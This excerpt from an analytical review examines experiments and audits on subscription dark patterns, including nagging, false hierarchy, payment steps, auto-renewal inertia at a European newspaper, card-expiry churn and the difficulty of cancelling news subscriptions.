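| **Recorded as accepting** | Knew they were accepting | Probably accepted by mistake |
| **Recorded as refusing** | Probably refused by mistake | Knew they were refusing |

Comparing the recorded acceptance rate with the remembered one can miss mistakes that cancel out. If 5 percent of people accept by mistake and another 5 percent refuse by mistake, the two rates will be identical, although one person in ten has the wrong outcome. It also helps to ask what people think they agreed to, because someone who overlooked a hidden price may remember accepting but not know that they will be charged.

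Cookie banners produce a similar mistake without any trick wording. Farronato and colleagues found that 52.2 percent of participants believed closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat closing it as acceptance. A researcher who looked only at the websites' records would count people who made this mistake as having agreed to tracking.

### Nagging

Neither subscription experiment isolated nagging. In the first one, people who refused got further requests, but each new page also added an obstacle or an argument. The confirmation question in the 2020 experiment was also a further request, but its main feature was that people misread it. To measure nagging by itself, researchers have to repeat a request without making it more confusing, more shaming or harder to refuse.

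Kugler and colleagues tested nagging on its own, using privacy settings instead of a paid plan. They recruited more than 1,700 American adults to try what appeared to be a new video-streaming service. Sign-up included six privacy choices, such as whether to allow personalised advertising. In the nagging version, the site repeatedly asked people to reconsider choices that had protected their privacy. Other versions used obstruction, preselection or less prominent information. Kugler and colleagues say their results are the first published evidence that nagging works without other tactics.

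In most of these experiments, researchers usually can't tell whether someone who agrees to share data (say, after three requests) gave in or simply didn't mind. Kugler and colleagues addressed this by telling half of their participants to choose the most protective setting every time, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Anyone in that group who gave up data had failed at the task, whatever they felt about advertising. *Designed to Deceive*, from the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, reports that the instruction gave people some protection but the dark patterns still worked on many of them.

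This is good evidence that nagging can change what people choose, but it doesn't give a figure comparable to the 7 points for obstruction. The participants were giving up information, and none of these experiments measures the effect of nagging on a paid sign-up. People might hold out longer when giving in would cost them money every month, or they might give in sooner if they expected to be able to cancel.

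Being asked often may not be enough to wear people down. Farronato and colleagues showed banners at most every 10 minutes to half of their participants and at most every hour to the other half, and the difference had no significant effect on what people chose. But each banner concerned a new website, so participants were never asked to reconsider a choice they had already made. The experiment therefore tested fatigue, but not the other part of nagging, which is learning that your first answer wasn't treated as final.

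A clean test on a paid offer would make the same request to two groups and, in one of them, repeat it word for word to the people who refused. Those repeated requests can only add acceptances. Suppose 20 percent of people accept at first, and one person in twenty changes their answer when asked again, out of uncertainty or because they clicked the wrong button. Asking only the people who refused would raise acceptance by 4 points without wearing anyone down. The test therefore needs a third group, in which researchers also ask the people who accepted whether they are sure. This would show how many answers change in each direction when everyone is asked again.

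## Whether accepting means being willing to pay

Raising the price of the data protection plan barely changed acceptance in either of Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, although a higher price usually deters some buyers. In the first, they offered the plan at $2.99 a month to some participants and at $8.99 to others. In the second, the prices were $8.99 and $38.99, a difference of $360 a year. If about half of the participants saw each price, a gap in acceptance of more than roughly 4 percentage points in the first experiment, or 3 in the second, would have been distinguishable from chance. The mild screens, by comparison, raised acceptance by 14.5 points.

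Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the design of the choice, not the price, drove people's decisions. Someone tired of clicking might well accept just to get to the end, without thinking much about the bill. Zac and colleagues suspect that participants didn't feel that accepting cost them anything, which would also explain why the price made little difference. In the first experiment, the bill was six months away, so people could plan to cancel in time or doubt that it would ever arrive.

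The control group in the first experiment was too small to help decide between these explanations. If the dark patterns overrode the price, it should still have mattered to people who had a plain choice, whereas if accepting felt free, it should have mattered to nobody. But even if tripling the price had cut acceptance in the control group by a third, from 13.5 to 9 percent, the difference would have been within the margin of error.

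Another of their results suggests that participants didn't treat the plan as free. In the 2020 experiment, making the price easy to overlook raised acceptance by about 15 points, so many people must have refused because they noticed a charge. Participants seem to have cared whether there was a price but not how high it was. That would make sense if most of those who accepted despite the price expected to cancel or didn't believe they would be billed.

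### Adding a payment page

Zac and colleagues wanted to know how many people who accepted an offer would still accept it when asked for money. In spring 2022 they recruited 2,500 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and after exclusions they had 2,252 complete observations. Participants answered questions about themselves, including a short test of financial knowledge, and then reviewed the BeanStocks website, which advertised an investment service run by an algorithm. They then saw the thank-you offer, which mentioned that a payment page would follow.

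Zac and colleagues call the version with the pale grey "Reject" button *false hierarchy*, because it makes one option look more important than the other. People in the obstruction group had to get past two screens where they could only accept or ask for more information. The confirmshaming group saw wording that made accepting sound good and refusing sound bad.

Anyone who accepted then reached the payment step, where they had to either choose how much money to invest or cancel. The payment page was the same for everyone and contained no dark pattern, and nobody's card was charged.

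A fifth group of 462 people had to answer a trick question, "Do you prefer not to accept the offer?" A follow-up window was meant to check what they had intended, but recordings of the sessions showed that many people never saw it and refreshed the page or gave up. Zac and colleagues discarded this group, which left 1,790 people:

| Version | People | Accepted the offer | Chose an amount to pay | Share of accepters who chose an amount |
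|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 443 | 48.8% | 7.9% | 16.2% |
| False hierarchy | 457 | 70.5% | 15.1% | 21.4% |
| Obstruction | 439 | 61.3% | 9.6% | 15.6% |
| Confirmshaming | 451 | 55.4% | 11.3% | 20.4% |

Across the four groups, 1,057 people accepted and 197 chose an amount, so more than four in five of those who accepted never chose one. That proportion may not apply to Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, because their participants believed that accepting was final. The BeanStocks reviewers knew they would get another chance to back out, and some may have clicked "Proceed to payment" out of curiosity. That would help explain why nearly half of the control group accepted, compared with 11.3 percent in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment.

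Choosing an amount also falls short of paying. The participants didn't have to find their cards and type in the numbers, and some would probably have stopped at that step. An investment is a milder commitment than a subscription, because people who put £10 into shares still own the shares.

### Which effects survived

The differences from the control group, in percentage points and with margins of error, were:

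| Version | Effect on accepting | Effect on choosing an amount |
|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | +21.7 (±6.3) | +7.2 (±4.1) |
| Obstruction | +12.5 (±6.5) | +1.7 (±3.7) |
| Confirmshaming | +6.7 (±6.5) | +3.4 (±3.9) |

All three tactics raised acceptance, although the effect of confirmshaming only just exceeded its margin of error and was no longer statistically significant once Zac and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. At the payment step, only false hierarchy had a clear effect. Confirmshaming may have had one too, but if it had none, a gap as large as the one observed would still arise by chance about one time in 12. Obstruction had no detectable effect.

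False hierarchy also beat obstruction at the first click, by about 9 points. The cookie-banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues found the reverse, with hiding the "reject" button having the largest effect and greying out buttons having almost none. One possible reason is that people took the pale BeanStocks button for a disabled one and thought they couldn't refuse, which would make false hierarchy work much like obstruction. The control group's button was also bright red, which may have drawn unusual attention to refusing. The ranking of tactics evidently depends a good deal on how designers implement them.

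### Whether the payment step weakened the dark patterns

Zac and colleagues conclude that a payment step makes dark patterns less effective, and that people are most vulnerable when a company already has their card details and can complete a sale with one click. The effects did shrink at the payment step when measured in percentage points, but two of them grew when measured as ratios. False hierarchy multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.4 and the rate of choosing an amount by 1.9. The corresponding figures are 1.1 and 1.4 for confirmshaming, and 1.3 and 1.2 for obstruction. The payment ratios are imprecise because only 35 people in the control group chose an amount, but there is no sign that people who accepted under pressure were especially likely to back out.

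The low number of extra payments under obstruction can be explained without the backlash that Zac and colleagues suggest. Obstruction produced 12.5 extra acceptances per 100 people. In the control group, 16.2 percent of people who accepted went on to choose an amount. At that rate, the extra acceptances would have led to 2 more commitments per 100 people, and the actual increase was 1.7. Detecting an effect of 2 points reliably would take about 3,200 people per group, and each group had about 450, so it would be wrong to conclude that obstruction increases acceptances but not payments.

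The shares in the last column of the first table also need caution, because random assignment made the four groups similar, but not necessarily the people in each group who accepted. Those who accept only when the "Reject" button is grey may be less keen on investing than those who accept anyway, or less attentive. The fairest measure of a tactic at the payment step is therefore the share of all people assigned to it, including those who refused at the start, who commit money.

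The experiment also had no group that could buy with a single click, so we can compare what people did before and after the payment page appeared, but we can't tell what they would have done without it. People might click less readily if they knew the click would charge a stored card. To measure the effect of the payment step, researchers would have to show the page to a random subset of participants and let the others buy immediately.

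The conclusion about stored cards is still plausible. If a company can charge people as soon as they click, every extra acceptance is an extra sale, and nobody gets the chance to reconsider that stopped most people who accepted the BeanStocks offer. But Zac and colleagues didn't vary the price, so the puzzle about price remains. We don't know whether a payment page would have made people more sensitive to it.

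### Whether less educated people are more susceptible

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to mild dark patterns. Zac and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. The conflict matters to regulators, who have to decide whether to protect everyone or focus on certain groups.

A group's susceptibility is how much pressure raises its acceptance rate, not how often it accepts. Suppose that 15 percent of less educated people accept a plain offer and 35 percent accept under pressure, while for graduates the figures are 10 and 20 percent. The pressure adds 20 percentage points for the first group and 10 for the second, so the difference in susceptibility is 10 points. Comparing only the people under pressure would give a gap of 15 points, but 5 of those points exist without any pressure, perhaps because less educated people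 have more use for the product.

Zac and colleagues estimated this difference between effects directly, using a six-level education scale that ran from GCSEs, the exams British pupils take at 16, to a doctorate. The effect of the dark patterns on acceptance changed by only 0.1 percentage points for each step up the scale, but the margin of error was about 4 points per step. An undergraduate degree is three steps above GCSEs, so the data are consistent with graduates being about 12 points less susceptible than people who stopped at GCSEs, which would be a large difference. The experiment doesn't support the claim that education protects people, but it can't rule the claim out.

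The tactics also differed. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild version got most of its acceptances from a first page with no "Decline" button, which is a form of obstruction. In the BeanStocks experiment, obstruction was the only tactic whose effect appeared to decrease with education. The decrease was 3.3 points per level of education, with a margin of error of 4.9 points, so it may well be chance. It is still possible that education helps people get past a missing button but doesn't help them notice a pale one. The samples may also matter, since Luguri and Strahilevitz weighted theirs to match the American census, while the lowest level on the British education scale was GCSEs.

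Age made more difference than education. For every ten years of age, the effects of false hierarchy and confirmshaming on acceptance grew by about 5 points. The effect of obstruction shrank by about 4 points, although that estimate is less certain. Zac and colleagues suggest that obstruction exploits impatience, and older participants described themselves as slightly more patient. None of these age differences was detectable at the payment step.

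### Buying something worthless

Even a real payment doesn't show that a dark pattern has harmed the buyer, since some people who buy because of it may be glad to have the product. One solution is to sell something worthless, so that every purchase is a mistake. Nochenson and Grossklags did this with real money in *I Didn’t Want That! An Experiment on Interventions for Deceptive Post-Transaction Marketing* (2017).

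They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them a $1.50 bonus to spend in an online music shop. Each person had to buy exactly one song for 99 cents and could keep the rest. After the checkout, a page styled similarly to the shop offered a "50% discount" on a second copy of the song. People who read the small print could learn that they would pay 50 cents for a file they already had. Those who bought it kept one cent instead of 51. The stakes were real but small, as in Salvi and colleagues' choice between a book and a dollar.

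In the group that went straight from the checkout to the offer, 17 of 91 people (18.7 percent) bought the second copy. The researchers wanted to know whether a warning would help, so they told other groups that the next page would contain an offer from a third party:

| Warning before the offer | Bought the second copy |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Small box on the checkout page | 18.1% |
| Full page for 5 seconds | 16.5% |
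| Full page for 10 seconds | 17.7% |
| Full page until the person clicked "Okay" | 9.0% |

Only the warning that people had to click to dismiss made a noticeable difference. It halved purchases, but the evidence is weak. The reduction of 9.7 percentage points has a margin of error of 9.8, and testing four warnings made it more likely that one would appear to work by chance. The figures also leave out 46 people who quit on the offer page and gave up their pay. Most of them probably didn't want the song, so the true purchase rates are a little lower than those in the table.

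Everyone saw the same misleading page, so the experiment can't show how many purchases the page caused. To measure this, Nochenson and Grossklags would have needed a second group that saw a plain offer, such as "You already have this song. Would you like to pay 50 cents for another copy?" Hardly anyone would be likely to say yes, so most of the 18.7 percent presumably misunderstood what they were buying. Participants already had the money in their accounts and could spend it without entering a card number, as customers can when a shop has stored their details.

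After the shopping, participants rated the offer from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 among buyers and 1.7 among everyone else. The buyers may have been justifying their purchase, or they may have believed they were getting something useful, such as safer delivery. So although they bought something worthless, we can't say they acted against their own judgment at the time. To show that, a researcher has to find out what people think a product is worth before anyone tries to sell it to them.

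### The transaction test

In *The transaction test* (2026), Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues ask people to put a price on something and then check whether a web page gets them to contradict themselves. They tried the method on 7,430 people in Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

Participants first said how much data protection was worth to them in an entertainment package, on a scale from nothing to €5 or more. The researchers also asked them to value four other features, such as early access to films, to make the study's purpose less obvious. Later, participants had to choose between two packages that were the same except that one protected their data, while the other was cheaper and sold the data to third parties. The researchers set the discount €2.50 below the value each person had given. Someone who valued data protection at €4, for example, would save €1.50 by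 giving it up, which would leave them €2.50 worse off by their own valuation.

An inconsistent choice also cost participants real money. They earned €5 if they chose the package that fitted their earlier answer and 50 cents if they didn't. The researchers explained this in advance and checked that participants understood it.

Let M be the value a person puts on a feature and p the extra price of getting it. A choice is inconsistent if the person buys the feature when p is higher than M, or goes without it when M is higher than p. The researchers compare the share of inconsistent choices on an altered page and a plain page, and the altered design fails the test if it raises that share. They have to assume that the value of a feature doesn't depend on what else is in the package.

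Bogliacino and colleagues tried three dark patterns. *Hidden information* replaced the line about data protection with three dots, which people had to click to read it. An emotional message urged people to take the cheaper package and not waste time looking for something to watch. The third pattern added a picture matched to the person's personality. Extroverts saw a group of friends in front of the television, and introverts saw someone relaxing alone. Some participants chose under time pressure, losing money for every second they took. The others could take their time and earned a little extra for explaining their choice.

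| Version | Inconsistent choices, no time pressure | Inconsistent choices, time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Hidden information | +12.3 points | +5.8 points |
| Emotional message | +6.0 points | +4.2 points |
| Emotional message and matched picture | +9.8 points | +5.5 points |

Without time pressure, the dark patterns raised inconsistent choices by 6 to 12 points. The margins of error are about 6 points, so the effects of hidden information and the matched picture are clear, but the effect of the emotional message alone is borderline. Under time pressure, all three effects are about the size of their margins or smaller. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that haste had already led the most susceptible people to choose inconsistently, leaving fewer for the dark patterns to affect.

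More than a third of people contradicted themselves even on the plain page, a high rate given that consistent choices paid ten times as much. Some may have given a careless valuation at the start. Others may have taken the choice page literally, since it told them to pick the package they preferred and didn't repeat the payment rule. Both problems affected all groups alike, so they don't explain why the dark patterns made things worse. But they make an inconsistent choice weak evidence about any one person.

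### Steering people towards the better choice

To rule out careless valuations, Bogliacino and colleagues ran a second study, with 409 Italians, in which they told participants how many points each feature was worth to them. They paid participants the total value of their chosen package minus its price. As before, the discount for giving up data protection was always too small to be worth taking.

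On the plain page, 36 percent of people chose the cheaper package, compared with 79 percent when information was hidden. The page hid the line about data protection for both packages, so anyone who didn't click on the dots to reveal it saw two similar packages at different prices and had good reason to choose the cheaper one. This resembles the hidden price in Luguri and Strahilevitz's 2020 experiment. In both cases people decided without a fact they needed, which can happen even to someone calm and sensible.

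The researchers also made two versions of a page with a colored button and the words "Selected for you!" One version promoted the package without data protection, and 53 percent of people chose it, 17 points more than on the plain page. The other promoted the package with data protection in the same way, and 21 percent chose the package without it, 16 points fewer than on the plain page. An experiment that measured only whether the design changed people's choices would count both versions as about equally manipulative. The transaction test separates them because the first version led people away from the choice that suited them and the second led them towards it.

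Some people would object to the helpful version too, because they think nobody should steer customers with tricks, even for their own good. The transaction test doesn't address this objection, since it measures whether people end up with a choice that fits their values and ignores how they got there. It is a good test of harm, but it misses manipulation that leads people to such a choice.

### When a second look helps

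In their first study, Bogliacino and colleagues also tested a remedy in which some participants saw a summary of their choice and had to confirm or change it. This made no detectable difference. By contrast, a payment page stopped most of the BeanStocks accepters, and a click-through warning may have halved purchases of the second song.

The difference may lie in what people learned from the extra page. The summary repeated a choice they had just made, while the warning showed that someone else was about to sell them something, and the payment page contained a request for money. Delay alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the 5- and 10-second warnings in the music shop had hardly any effect. Making the cost hard to miss may be more useful than slowing purchases down, which Zac and colleagues think their results support.

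### Choosing what to count

When a company can charge a stored card, clicking to accept completes the sale, so the acceptance rate is the figure that matters. It measures how much a design changes what people do when asked, but not whether they would enter their card details or whether the product is worth the price to them.

When customers have to pay in a separate step, researchers should count commitments to pay. These are much rarer than clicks. In the BeanStocks experiment, groups that were ample for measuring acceptance were too small to show whether obstruction led to any extra payments. But a commitment is better evidence than a click of what a person is willing to give up, though it can still be a mistake, as it was for the music shop's customers.

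Counting the choices that go against what people said they valued comes closest to measuring harm. For a subscription, researchers could ask people what several services, including online backup, would be worth to them, and later offer the backup at a price above their answer. If someone who said $5 a month agrees to pay $8, they are paying $3 a month more than they said it was worth. However, the early question may make people think harder about the price and so be harder to manipulate.

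The method also assumes that the design doesn't change what the product is worth to people. That is reasonable for a grey button, but not for a chatbot that mixes pressure with useful facts. Researchers would therefore need to ask people again after the conversation what the product is worth to them and, if the answer has changed, find out why.

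## Cancellation after sign-up

People who accept a subscription under pressure can usually cancel it later, but cancellations are an unreliable measure of regretted sign-ups. Many people who want to leave do nothing for months, so a low cancellation rate in the first few weeks is weak evidence that people wanted what they signed up for. Other people cancel without regretting the sign-up, because they only wanted a cheap trial.

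### Plans to cancel

Luguri and Strahilevitz couldn't observe cancellations, because nobody in their experiments had actually been signed up for a plan. Instead, in 2020 they asked participants who said they had accepted the plan how likely they were to cancel it, on a seven-point scale. Of these participants, 73.7 percent chose 4 or higher, and 21.1 percent said they would definitely cancel. Because 4 is the middle of the scale, the first figure includes people who were unsure, so it isn't clear evidence of widespread regret.

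People who plan to cancel don't necessarily regret signing up. Someone may want a few months of data protection and intend to leave afterwards, and would have the same intention after a plain offer. The figures also miss the people with the most to regret, who signed up by mistake because of the trick question and didn't plan to cancel because they didn't know they had a subscription.

### A newspaper that varied the default

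To find out what people do when the bills are real, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, ran an experiment with a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, readers who had used up their free articles, or who clicked on an article for subscribers only, saw an offer of a trial subscription. The researchers randomly varied three features of the offer, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

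| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | Subscription continues unless the reader cancels (auto-renewal) | Subscription ends unless the reader renews (auto-cancel) |
| Length of the trial | Two weeks | Four weeks |
| Price of the trial | Free | €0.99 |

After the trial, a subscription cost the same for everyone: €19.99 a month for two months, then €34.99 a month. Readers had to enter their payment details to start either kind of trial, so signing up for auto-renewal took no extra effort. (A technical error let one of the eight groups skip this step, and the researchers left that group out of their main analysis.) Renewing took one click on a link in an email. To cancel, readers had to phone the call centre, use the contact page, or send a letter or an email.

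The seven remaining groups contained about 1.4 million readers, and the researchers followed their subscriptions until April 2020. They counted every subscription a reader took out, including those on contracts outside the experiment.

| Outcome | Auto-renewal compared with auto-cancel |
|---|---|
| Readers who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Share of days subscribed, first months after the trial | 20–38% higher |
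| Readers who subscribed at any time in the 20 months after the trial | 7% fewer |
| Readers who subscribed at any time, including the trial period | 23% fewer |

These are large relative changes in small numbers. During the trial period, about 34 in every 10,000 readers subscribed if their offer cancelled automatically, compared with 22 in 10,000 if it renewed automatically. Apparently, the other 12 would have subscribed under auto-cancel but were put off by auto-renewal because they noticed the terms and expected trouble cancelling.

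People who accepted auto-renewal tended to stay, so for several months the auto-renewal groups spent more days subscribed than the auto-cancel groups, despite their slow start. The lead then shrank as people eventually cancelled, and after about a year the auto-cancel groups were ahead.

The readers also reacted to small price differences. Charging €0.99 for the trial instead of nothing cut the number of subscribers in the trial period by 9 percent, but Luguri and Strahilevitz's participants barely reacted to much larger differences. The products and countries differed, but the comparison supports the suspicion that accepting felt free to many of those participants. Miller and colleagues roughly estimate that auto-renewal put readers off as much as adding €4 to the price of the trial would.

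### Whether those who stayed were reading

People might stay because they enjoy the newspaper, so the researchers looked at how much subscribers read. They compared people who had taken the two-week trial for €0.99:

| In the two weeks after the trial period | Visited the site at all | Average pages visited |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-renewal, still subscribed (85 people) | 49.4% | 23.6 |
| Auto-cancel, still subscribed (75 people) | 90.7% | 62.6 |
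| Auto-cancel, no longer subscribed (400 people) | 49.3% | 12.2 |

Half of those who stayed under auto-renewal didn't visit the site once in those two weeks. They were no more likely to visit than people whose subscriptions had ended, who could read only the free articles. The researchers conclude that auto-renewal subscribers weren't using what they paid for. Many weren't, but their average of 23.6 pages is about twice the figure for former subscribers, so some must have read a good deal. The groups are small, and people who didn't read in those two weeks may have read later.

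### A lasting deterrent

The 7 percent shortfall after the trial is harder to explain, because by then all readers could choose from the same contracts. Miller and colleagues think that the auto-renewal offer itself put some readers off the newspaper, an effect they call "spite". Another possibility is that fewer people in the auto-renewal groups had tried the newspaper, so fewer had discovered that they liked it. The free trial is evidence against this, because it brought in more people than the €0.99 trial but had no detectable lasting effect on subscriptions.

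If they are right, an offer can make a seller lose customers for many months. A mood question asked within minutes, like Luguri and Strahilevitz's, would not detect this.

Readers could be cautious about auto-renewal only because the newspaper told them about it before they signed up. A seller who hides the price or asks a trick question removes this protection. The drop in take-up is therefore evidence that some people avoid unattractive terms they can see, but not that they can protect themselves from terms they overlook.

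### How long an unwanted subscription lasts

Miller and colleagues couldn't observe which subscribers wanted to leave, so they estimated how many did by comparing the two kinds of trial. They assumed that anyone who took an auto-renewal trial would also have taken an auto-cancel one. Under auto-cancel, people who want the newspaper renew and the rest drop out. Under auto-renewal, those who want it stay, along with the unwilling subscribers, meaning those who would have dropped out if staying had required a click.

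By this method, at least 23 percent of those who took an auto-renewal trial were unwilling subscribers in the first month after it. Their number then fell by about 14 percent a month. The researchers also fitted a fuller model, in which some people always cancel on time and others, called inert, often fail to act. They estimated that inert subscribers had an 81 to 85 percent chance each month of not cancelling a subscription they no longer wanted, depending on which subscribers the analysis included.

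The method assumes that renewing takes no effort. If some people valued the newspaper but never got around to clicking the renewal link, the method would wrongly count similar people under auto-renewal as unwilling subscribers. The researchers reply that anyone who wants to read the newspaper will visit the site, where a message invites them to renew. This is reasonable for a daily newspaper but would be less convincing for a backup subscription, which people can value for years without opening it.

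If the monthly chance of not cancelling is 85 percent, the share of inert, unwilling subscribers who remain after n months is 0.85ⁿ:

| | 81% chance of not cancelling | 85% chance of not cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Still subscribed after 1 month | 81% | 85% |
| Still subscribed after 6 months | 28% | 38% |
| Still subscribed after 12 months | 8% | 14% |
| Average time until cancelling | 5.3 months | 6.7 months |

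The average time to cancel is 1 divided by the monthly chance of cancelling, or 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 months, including the month of cancellation. That means an average of 5.7 unwanted payments. At the newspaper's prices, an inert reader who wanted to leave as soon as the trial ended would pay about €175 before cancelling.

### Why 30 days is too short

Suppose 100 people accept a backup plan and 60 of them regret it. If all 60 are inert, each with a 15 percent chance of cancelling in the first month, about 9 will have cancelled after 30 days. A researcher who used the cancellation rate to measure regret would report 9 percent instead of 60.

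But not everyone is inert. Miller and colleagues estimate that 35 to 55 percent of readers would cancel on time. If half of the 60 people cancel promptly and the other half are inert, about 35 will have left after 30 days, which is much closer to 60 but still far too low. A long free period, like the one in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, would make the undercount worse because people have no bill to remind them.

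A longer follow-up includes more subscribers who regretted signing up, but also more who later changed their minds. Someone who cancels after a year may have wanted the plan for the first ten months, so researchers can't fix the measure just by extending the follow-up.

### Counting everyone who saw the offer

In the newspaper experiment, auto-renewal reduced the total number of subscribers, but studying cancellation only among people who signed up would have made it look very successful. The share of trial takers who stayed as paying subscribers for at least a month was 1,200 percent higher under auto-renewal than under auto-cancel.

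The comparison misleads partly because it leaves out readers who refused an auto-renewal trial but would have taken an auto-cancel one. It also leaves out people who turned down the auto-cancel trial, or let it lapse, and later subscribed on a different contract. To include them, the researchers have to count everyone who saw each offer, as with the BeanStocks payment page. About 211,000 readers saw each version of the offer for a two-week €0.99 trial. After the trial period, 545 readers in the auto-renewal group subscribed at some point, compared with 617 in the auto-cancel group.

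The people who sign up also differ between the groups. Miller and colleagues estimate that those who took auto-renewal were up to 30 percent more likely to be inert than readers in general. Many inert people stayed away because they knew they would forget to cancel, but others signed up because they wrongly expected to cancel on time. They estimate that this second group made up only 8 to 17 percent of inert readers but was up to five times as common among those who took auto-renewal as in the population. A study of existing subscribers would therefore greatly overestimate how many people fail to foresee their own inertia.

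The same problem arises when researchers compare a dark pattern with a plain offer. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Plain offer | Shaming refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 200 |
| Later cancelled | 40 | 120 |
| Still subscribed | 60 | 80 |
| Cancellation rate among those who accepted | 40% | 60% |

Counting all 1,000 people in each group, shaming led to 100 more acceptances and 80 more cancellations. If shaming put nobody off and didn't change what people who would have accepted the plain offer did later, 80 percent of the people it won over cancelled. The cancellation rate rose by only 20 percentage points because about 100 of the 200 people in the right-hand column would have accepted the plain offer.

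The cancellation rate among people who accepted can also fall because a design is annoying. The design might annoy the most decisive people into refusing, leaving mostly people who are slow to cancel. The design would then seem to have produced more satisfied customers.

### What happens when a payment card expires

A newspaper is only one product, and its readers may be unusually careful. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (*Selling Subscriptions*, 2025) found similar inertia in payment card network records for ten large American subscription services. When a card is replaced because it expired or went missing, customers usually have to give the new details to each company that bills them, so someone who does nothing loses a subscription that would otherwise have continued.

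About 2 percent of a service's original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement. When a card expires has little to do with how much someone enjoys a service, so the increase probably came largely from people who had been paying for something they no longer wanted.

Customers might instead have moved their subscriptions to a different card, but their spending on petrol and groceries soon returned to its earlier level, so they didn't generally abandon the replaced account. Some may have valued the service, but not enough to type in a card number. About one in five accounts that dropped a service for at least two months eventually resumed it, which suggests that some lapses weren't considered decisions to leave.

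The researchers fitted one model in which people stay because they aren't paying attention and another in which they stay because cancelling is a nuisance. In the inattention model, subscribers had on average an 18 percent chance of making an active decision in an ordinary month, so an unwilling subscriber had about an 82 percent chance of staying that month, almost the same as at the newspaper.

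Services vary widely around this average, though. The chance of making an active decision was 50 percent a month at one service and less than 5 percent at another. After six months, about 2 percent of unwilling subscribers would remain at the first and 76 percent at the second. Researchers therefore cannot use the newspaper's 85 percent to correct the cancellation figures of another product.

Inertia raised the services' revenue by an average of 87 percent in the attention model and 120 percent in the nuisance model. In the published version, in the *American Economic Review*, Einav and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling revenue. But they assume the same people would have signed up without inertia. If customers foresee their inertia, as many of the newspaper's readers did, some will never subscribe, and the seller gains less. At the newspaper, auto-renewal brought in only about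 2.5 cents more per reader, on average revenue of 29 cents, and by the sixteenth month the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the card study, Strulov-Shlain argues that the right remedy depends on why people don't cancel. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten about a subscription but does little for someone who dreads the phone call, and an easier cancellation page does the reverse. The card records can't separate the two causes. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, but they call their evidence circumstantial. They estimate that, under a model of either cause, requiring people to choose again every six months would remove nearly half of the extra revenue.

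### How hard news sites make it to leave

Some of the nuisance of cancelling is deliberate. Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Staying at the Roach Motel*, posed as customers from Germany, the Netherlands, England, Texas and California. In early 2023 they took out 67 subscriptions on 34 news sites and cancelled them all, recording every step. They could cancel 63 online. The other four required phone calls. Three of the calls took about three minutes each, and one took more than ten.

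The European customers needed an average of 3.5 clicks to subscribe to sites in their own countries and 4.9 to cancel. The American customers needed 3.5 and 5.8. The researchers published click counts for both subscribing and cancelling on 30 sites. If the Texan figures are used for the American sites, cancelling took more clicks on 24 sites, the same number on five, and fewer on one.

Clicks are a crude measure, and an extra click or two can understate how much harder it is to cancel. The count excluded the clicks needed to choose answers in exit surveys, which most of the American sites made compulsory. The Daily Wire made people answer three questions and type the word "CONFIRM". The Financial Times showed its departing customer a preselected yearly plan and a "Confirm change" button that would have upgraded the subscription instead of ending it. The real cancel button was at the bottom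 of the page. Bloomberg required ten clicks and an exchange with a scripted chatbot, a much simpler obstacle than chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

Some sites made cancelling easier. The Washington Post made its "Continue to cancel" button more prominent than the alternative. In a case study from the Lenfest Institute, about two thirds of the newspapers listed were fairly easy to cancel, taking less than five minutes.

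Sheil and colleagues also found that seven of the nine American sites offered their Texan customer a discount to stay. Such discounts give people a reason to start cancelling even if they are happy with the subscription, so a company's record of attempted cancellations will include some people who only wanted a lower price.

The researchers always kept going until they had cancelled, so the audit documents the obstacles but not how many real customers gave up at the survey or the phone number. The Wall Street Journal let its Californian customer cancel online in five clicks but made the Texan one phone. California requires companies to offer online cancellation to people who subscribed online, while Texas had no such rule. A researcher with the newspaper's records could help estimate the effect of these obstacles by comparing how long subscribers in the two states kept their subscriptions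 before and after the Californian rule took effect. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since other things might have changed in one state and not the other, but it would measure the behaviour of real paying customers.

### Experiments on the difficulty of cancelling

Experiments that randomise the difficulty of cancelling appear to be rare, and the nearest ones don't measure whether real customers give up. One study listed in Brignull's Deceptive Patterns catalogue used described situations to compare transparent cancellation processes with ones full of dark patterns. The dark patterns reduced trust by 28 percent and usability scores by 54 percent. This is good evidence that people dislike such processes, but they might still complete them.

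Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They gave people and AI agents that operate websites tasks to complete on pages containing 16 kinds of dark pattern. One kind added unnecessary steps, and the study counted participants as overcoming it if they finished the task anyway. But the researchers had set the task, so finishing it showed persistence with an assignment. A subscriber at home can put off cancelling until next month, which is probably how most obstruction succeeds.

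The newspaper experiment is still the best evidence with real money, although it varied whether people had to cancel, not how hard cancelling was. Every auto-renewal subscriber faced the same call centre and contact page, so we don't know how much of the 85 percent came from forgetting and how much from the lack of a cancel button. In the paper's model, the effort of cancelling is equivalent to losing only about 22 cents, which points to forgetting. But that estimate depends on the model's assumptions and has a confidence interval of 2 to 76 cents.

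In *Redesigning Trust*, Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues (2026) propose ranking cancellation processes by difficulty by counting navigation steps (S), compulsory inputs (I) and prompts such as "Are you sure?" (P). The total effort is C = w₁S + w₂I + w₃P, where the weights represent how much trouble each kind of action is.

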